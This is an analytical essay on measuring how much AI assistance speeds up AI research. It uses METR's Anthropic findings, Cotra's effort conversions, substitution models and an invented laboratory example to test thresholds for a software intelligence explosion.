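A faster pace can also have causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in late 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their early progress. They are therefore a weaker explanation for a change after October 2025, although laboratories were still improving the method.

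### From the pace of progress to research effort

Making software progress m times as fast takes m^(1/λ) times the research effort, so at λ = 0.75 doubling the pace takes 2.5 times the effort. The 2.5 times includes increases from all sources, including extra staff and chips.

METR's index measures capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as software. Cotra allows for this. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the entire acceleration, so software progress must speed up by a larger factor than capabilities do. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one log point a year. Doubling the total from two to four would then require raising software's contribution from one to three. Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because of uncertainty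 about the acceleration and its causes.

Cotra then converts the gain in software progress into a gain in labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute stays on its old path, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4- to 9-fold. That is enough only at first, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the required gain is now about tenfold and notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report.

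As with a century of progress in a decade, research effort must jump at the start and then grow m times as fast as usual, measured in log points. The table shows how far effort must rise above its old path, assuming that it used to triple each year, that λ is 0.75 and that labour's weight is 0.55. The last two columns give the rise in labour needed if experimental compute stays on its old path.

| Speed-up in software progress | Effort, at the start | Effort, after a year | Labour alone, at the start | Labour alone, after a year |
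|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 4.3 | 39 | 14 | 780 |

A 12-fold gain in labour could sustain software progress at about 1.6 times its old pace for a year, but not at twice the old pace. Even with λ raised to 1, doubling the pace for a year would require a 26-fold gain. So the agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff reports is less reassuring than it looks. If progress was twice as fast for a year, at least one of the table's assumptions is probably wrong. Anthropic may have found a group of unusually easy improvements, or its experimental compute may have grown faster than before.

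Cotra also compares a tenfold gain to one researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes, and warns against picturing it as ten researchers, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. If all of AI's contribution sped up researchers in this way, the λ = 1 figures would be the right ones for labour.

### Subtracting staff and computing power

To work out how much of the rise in research effort came from AI, we have to subtract the part that came from staff and compute. Only growth above the earlier trend counts, because the laboratory needed its usual growth in staff and compute just to maintain its pace of progress as ideas got harder to find.

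Suppose software progress has doubled, so effort must be 2.5 times what it would have been, or 0.92 log points higher. In the same period, the laboratory has hired 30 percent more researchers than its old trend would predict and has 50 percent more experimental compute. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45,

staff: 0.55 × ln 1.3 = 0.14

compute: 0.45 × ln 1.5 = 0.18

remainder: 0.92 − 0.14 − 0.18 = 0.60 log points

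AI must then have multiplied labour by e^(0.60/0.55), or 3.0. Crediting AI with the whole increase would have given 5.4. Even the remainder is an upper estimate of AI's contribution, because it also includes better data, lucky discoveries and errors in the other figures.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, Lorica reports, though factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. But ruling out training compute leaves open how much came from experimental compute, which is the basis of Tadepalli's objection to crediting AI with 80 percent. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and more chips are available at a constant price, the cheapest way to use them is to increase experimental compute K-fold too. The pace of progress then rises by

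K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour accounts for 55 percent of this gain and compute for 45 percent, measured in logarithms. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else.

The constant price is the weak point, because a laboratory has to buy the extra chips or divert them from training and customers, which gets more expensive the more it needs. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that the cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's part of the joint gain to reach 80 percent. Barlark also quotes staff interviews that suggest experiments increased. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another felt limited by ideas and compute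 but no longer by code.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the compute nor the productivity gain, and 80 percent may be a fair estimate of what AI caused. The 44 percent is closer to what AI would have contributed if experimental compute had stayed on its old path, which is the relevant figure for a software intelligence explosion. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it about 1.4-fold.

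How much of a laboratory's acceleration is attributed to AI affects both safety policy and forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the acceleration plausibly comes from automated research rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early-warning threshold by mid-July. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its November 2026 forecast mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's research.

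### What a controlled measurement would need

A record of progress at one company cannot show what would have happened without AI, so researchers need a comparison group. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes trials that give the same AI research tasks to people working alone, AI systems working alone, and people working with AI. If people working with AI do better than AI alone, people are still contributing to the research.

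Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the results depend on both the participants' ability and the tasks. Well-defined work that divides easily suits AI systems, while long and ambiguous projects suit teams that include people. A trial of coding problems would therefore measure the speed-up in coding, and we would still need Amdahl's law or something like it to estimate the speed-up in research.

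A trial meant to measure research itself should use an outcome such as the training compute saved at a fixed level of performance, and should count the time spent reviewing and repairing AI's work. It must also control experimental compute. If AI quadruples labour and labour's weight is 0.55, a team with its usual chips would progress 2.1 times as fast, while a team that also received four times as many chips would progress four times as fast. If the AI-assisted teams can request more compute, the measured effect of AI will include the effect of the extra chips. A better design randomises both AI access and compute, so that some teams receive AI access, some extra compute, some both and some neither.

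Even a trial comparing teams with and without AI would miss the effects that teams have on each other. The measured gain would be too small if teams without AI use tools that colleagues built with it, and too large if teams with AI take chips from the others. Short trials also cannot show whether AI runs out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

Chan and colleagues list 14 measures, some of which concern human oversight of AI research. Others would provide numbers the conversions need, without requiring an experiment. Software that tracks how researchers divide their time could show what share of the work coding takes, though it raises privacy concerns. Compute spending as a share of total research spending would help set the weights of labour and compute. A breakdown of compute by activity would show whether experiments grew along with AI use. Chan and colleagues think companies could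 report most of this fairly easily, and suggest reporting commercially sensitive figures to governments confidentially.

Companies have begun to publish some of these measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists OpenAI's reports on the speed of experiments, agents' success rates and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Success and intervention rates are especially useful alongside a count of code, because an agent that needs constant correction can produce a lot of code while saving people little time.

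## One laboratory counted in five ways

We can compare the measures by applying all of them to one laboratory in the same year. The laboratory and its round numbers are invented.

| Input | Spending, year 0 | Growth in quantity | Change in price | Spending, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $1.0bn | 2-fold | none | $2.0bn |
| Experimental compute | $1.8bn | 3-fold | −30% | $3.78bn |
| Inference compute for agents | $0.2bn | 10-fold | −30% | $1.4bn |
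| Total | $3.0bn | | | $7.18bn |

The laboratory starts with 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 million each in both years. In year 0 its AI agents do the work of another 100. By year 1, an agent of the same ability needs a third of the computing power and the laboratory has ten times as much inference compute, so it can run 30 times as many agents, the equivalent of 3,000 researchers. The laboratory's software efficiency in training also triples.

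### Growth in research input

By headcount, the measure Eth and Davidson use for AI software, research input doubles.

Bloom and colleagues' method divides spending by the researcher's wage. The budget could hire 3,000 people in year 0 and 7,180 in year 1, so measured input grows 2.4-fold. This estimate is too low because compute has become cheaper. At year 0 prices, year 1's inputs would have cost $9.4 billion, or 3.1 times the original budget.

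The cost-weighted index of Cunningham and colleagues takes the fall in prices into account. Averaged over the two years, researchers take 31 percent of spending, experiments 56 percent and inference 13 percent:

g_R = 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 1.10 + 0.13 × 2.30 = 1.13 log points

Research input therefore grows 3.1-fold. It would grow 2.8-fold using the spending shares from year 0 and 3.4-fold using those from year 1. The estimates differ mainly because inference rises from 7 to 19 percent of spending.

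A forecaster could instead count AI systems as researchers, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does. The number of agents grows 30-fold. Adding people and agents, as Whitfill and Wu do, gives 1,100 researchers in year 0 and 5,000 in year 1, a 4.5-fold rise in cognitive labour.

That total still leaves out experiments. The CES function combines the two, here with equal weights in year 0 and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5:

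R = 1 / (0.5/3 + 0.5/4.5) = 3.6

The table compares the five results. It also shows the return to research, r, assuming the year is typical of steady growth. Finally, it shows how much each measure would grow in a second year if every trend in the first table continued and agents again became three times as efficient.

| Measure of input | Growth in year 1 | r | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
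| Headcount | 2.0-fold | 1.58 | 2.0-fold |
| Spending divided by the wage | 2.4-fold | 1.26 | 3.0-fold |
| Cost-weighted index | 3.1-fold | 0.97 | 4.0-fold |
| People and agents | 4.5-fold | 0.73 | 19-fold |
| People, agents and experiments (σ = 0.5) | 3.6-fold | 0.85 | 4.5-fold |

In the last column, headcount doubles again, but every other measure grows faster than before because agents make up more of the total. The first year can therefore be typical of steady growth only under headcount. If headcount is the right measure, software efficiency should triple again in the second year, but if one of the others is right, software progress should start to speed up after a lag. A few years of records could help to choose between the measures if nothing else changed the pace of progress.

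### What r has to exceed

As in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, r times the percentage increase in research input from a 1 percent improvement in software has to exceed 1. The less research input increases, the higher r has to be.

With staff and budget fixed, better software changes neither the headcount nor spending divided by the wage. A forecaster who uses the headcount estimate of r = 1.58 therefore has to count AI agents as researchers to get any feedback. The forecaster also has to assume that computing power will grow as much with each new agent as it did with each past recruit. In the invented laboratory, experimental compute per researcher rose by half in a year.

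The threshold for the index depends on which inputs better software increases. The next table uses year 1 cost shares and assumes they stay constant, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Its last column shows r recalculated so that past and future efficiency gains count in the same way.

| What better software increases | Rise in research effort from 1% better software | r needed | r of the laboratory |
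|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, working alongside people | 0.195% | 5.1 | 0.86 |
| All cognitive labour, after full automation | 0.47% | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Cognitive labour and experiments | 1% | 1 | 0.58 |

The value of 0.97 came from counting inference as raw computing power. In the first two rows, better software also lets the same computing power run more agents. The threefold gain in the agents' efficiency during year 1 then has to count as input too, which raises input growth to 3.6-fold and lowers r to 0.86.

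The bottom row assumes that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This lowers the threshold to 1, but if the assumption holds in future, it presumably held in year 1 too. In that case, useful experiments grew ninefold rather than threefold, and r falls to 0.58. Ho and Whitfill's figures give a return of 0.96 for OpenAI's staff and compute, which the same correction would lower to about 0.58. An r estimated from raw computing power already reflects the benefit of efficiency gains, so a forecaster who leaves past gains out of the input but includes future ones counts that benefit twice.

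Some published returns already include labour's weight. In Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought, the median return is 1.2 and the threshold is 1. Their parameters are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for labour, so the return on labour alone is

0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2

The return on all inputs together is 0.6/0.25, or 2.4, and it has to exceed 2 for an explosion. In both versions, the return exceeds its threshold by 20 percent. Comparing 2.4 with a threshold of 1 would make the case for an explosion look much stronger than it is, and comparing 1.2 with a threshold of 2 would wrongly rule out an explosion.

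The choice of how to count research input can change the forecast for the invented laboratory from speeding up to slowing down. If λ is 0.6 and AI takes over all the research, a forecaster who uses r = 1.58 and ignores compute predicts that each doubling of software efficiency will take 14 percent less time than the one before. Using r = 0.86 and a labour share of 47 percent, the forecaster predicts that each doubling will take 33 percent longer.

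All these thresholds assume a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that if better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips or data, this economic feedback adds to the feedback from software. Progress could then accelerate even if r is below the threshold in the table, though this acceleration would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

### A thousand times as much cognitive labour

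Now suppose the laboratory keeps its year 1 experimental compute and raises its cognitive labour 1,000-fold, from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-equivalents. The table shows the resulting research effort under three assumptions about substitution. For the forecast, labour and compute have equal weights in year 1. The last column converts research effort into the pace of software progress using λ = 0.6, before ideas get harder to find.

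| Labour and experimental compute | Growth in effort, year 0 to year 1 | Growth with 1,000 times the labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 3.8-fold | 500-fold | 42 times as fast |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.7-fold | 32-fold | 8 times as fast |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 3.6-fold | 2-fold | 1.5 times as fast |

In the measured year, the choice of σ makes almost no difference to the result. Compute tripled while labour grew 4.5-fold, so labour per unit of compute rose by only half. In the forecast, that ratio rises 1,000-fold, and the choice of σ changes the result by a factor of 250.

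The weights matter much less. If they match the year 1 budget, 47 percent for labour and 53 percent for experiments, the three forecasts become 470-fold, 26-fold and 1.9-fold. If the weights are instead equal in year 0, the ceiling in the complements case is 1.7, because labour had already outgrown compute by year 1.

Even the 500-fold figure assumes that all 5 million researchers can find useful work. Trammell thinks full automation could bring a large but not unlimited one-time jump in the number who can.

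### Measurement or assumption?

The differences between headcount, spending divided by the wage, and the index are differences of measurement, which the laboratory could settle with its payroll, invoices and records of chip use. The result would still range from 2.8 to 3.4 depending on which year's cost shares are used, but monthly accounts would narrow that range.

All three forecasts start with the same laboratory and the same increase in labour, so the gap between 500-fold and 2-fold comes entirely from the assumption about σ. More accurate accounts for year 1 would not narrow the gap.

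The laboratory's purchases do offer a hint. Compute became 30 percent cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory bought 50 percent more experimental compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's method turns this into

σ = ln 1.5 / ln (1/0.7) = 1.1

If each experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest training run, and that run also tripled in size, the laboratory can run only as many experiments as before. The number of experiments per researcher halves, the price of each rises 2.1-fold, and the implied σ is 0.93. Neither result is near 0.5. But the laboratory may have had reasons other than price to buy compute, and we can't tell from one year's purchases what would happen if labour grew 1,000-fold.

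The 4.5-fold rise in cognitive labour depends on both measurement and assumption. The figure of 100 researcher-equivalents in year 0 is a measurement, but it is difficult to make and would probably require an experiment. If the agents had been worth only 20 researchers, cognitive labour would have grown 2.5-fold, and if they had been worth 500, it would have grown 11-fold.

Adding people and agents together also assumes that they are perfect substitutes, which the laboratory's budget makes doubtful. In year 0, each researcher-equivalent of AI work cost $2 million, twice as much as a person. In year 1 it cost about $470,000, less than half as much as a person. If agents and people were perfect substitutes, a laboratory that minimised its costs would have used no agents in year 0 and replaced its staff with agents as fast as it could in year 1. The laboratory used both in both years, which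 makes more sense if agents are good at some tasks and people at others, though slow hiring could also be part of the explanation.

Tadepalli's task model shows how much this could matter. If agents can do 30 percent of research tasks in both years and σ across tasks is 0.61, the laboratory's people and agents can together do as much research as 1,100 people in year 0 and about 3,800 in year 1. That is a 3.4-fold rise instead of 4.5-fold. Unlimited agents would raise the year 1 figure only to about 5,000. Agents would have to be capable of at least 95 percent of the tasks for them and the laboratory's 2,000 people to do the work of 5 million researchers. A forecast that starts with 1,000 times as much cognitive labour therefore assumes that AI can do nearly all of the research.
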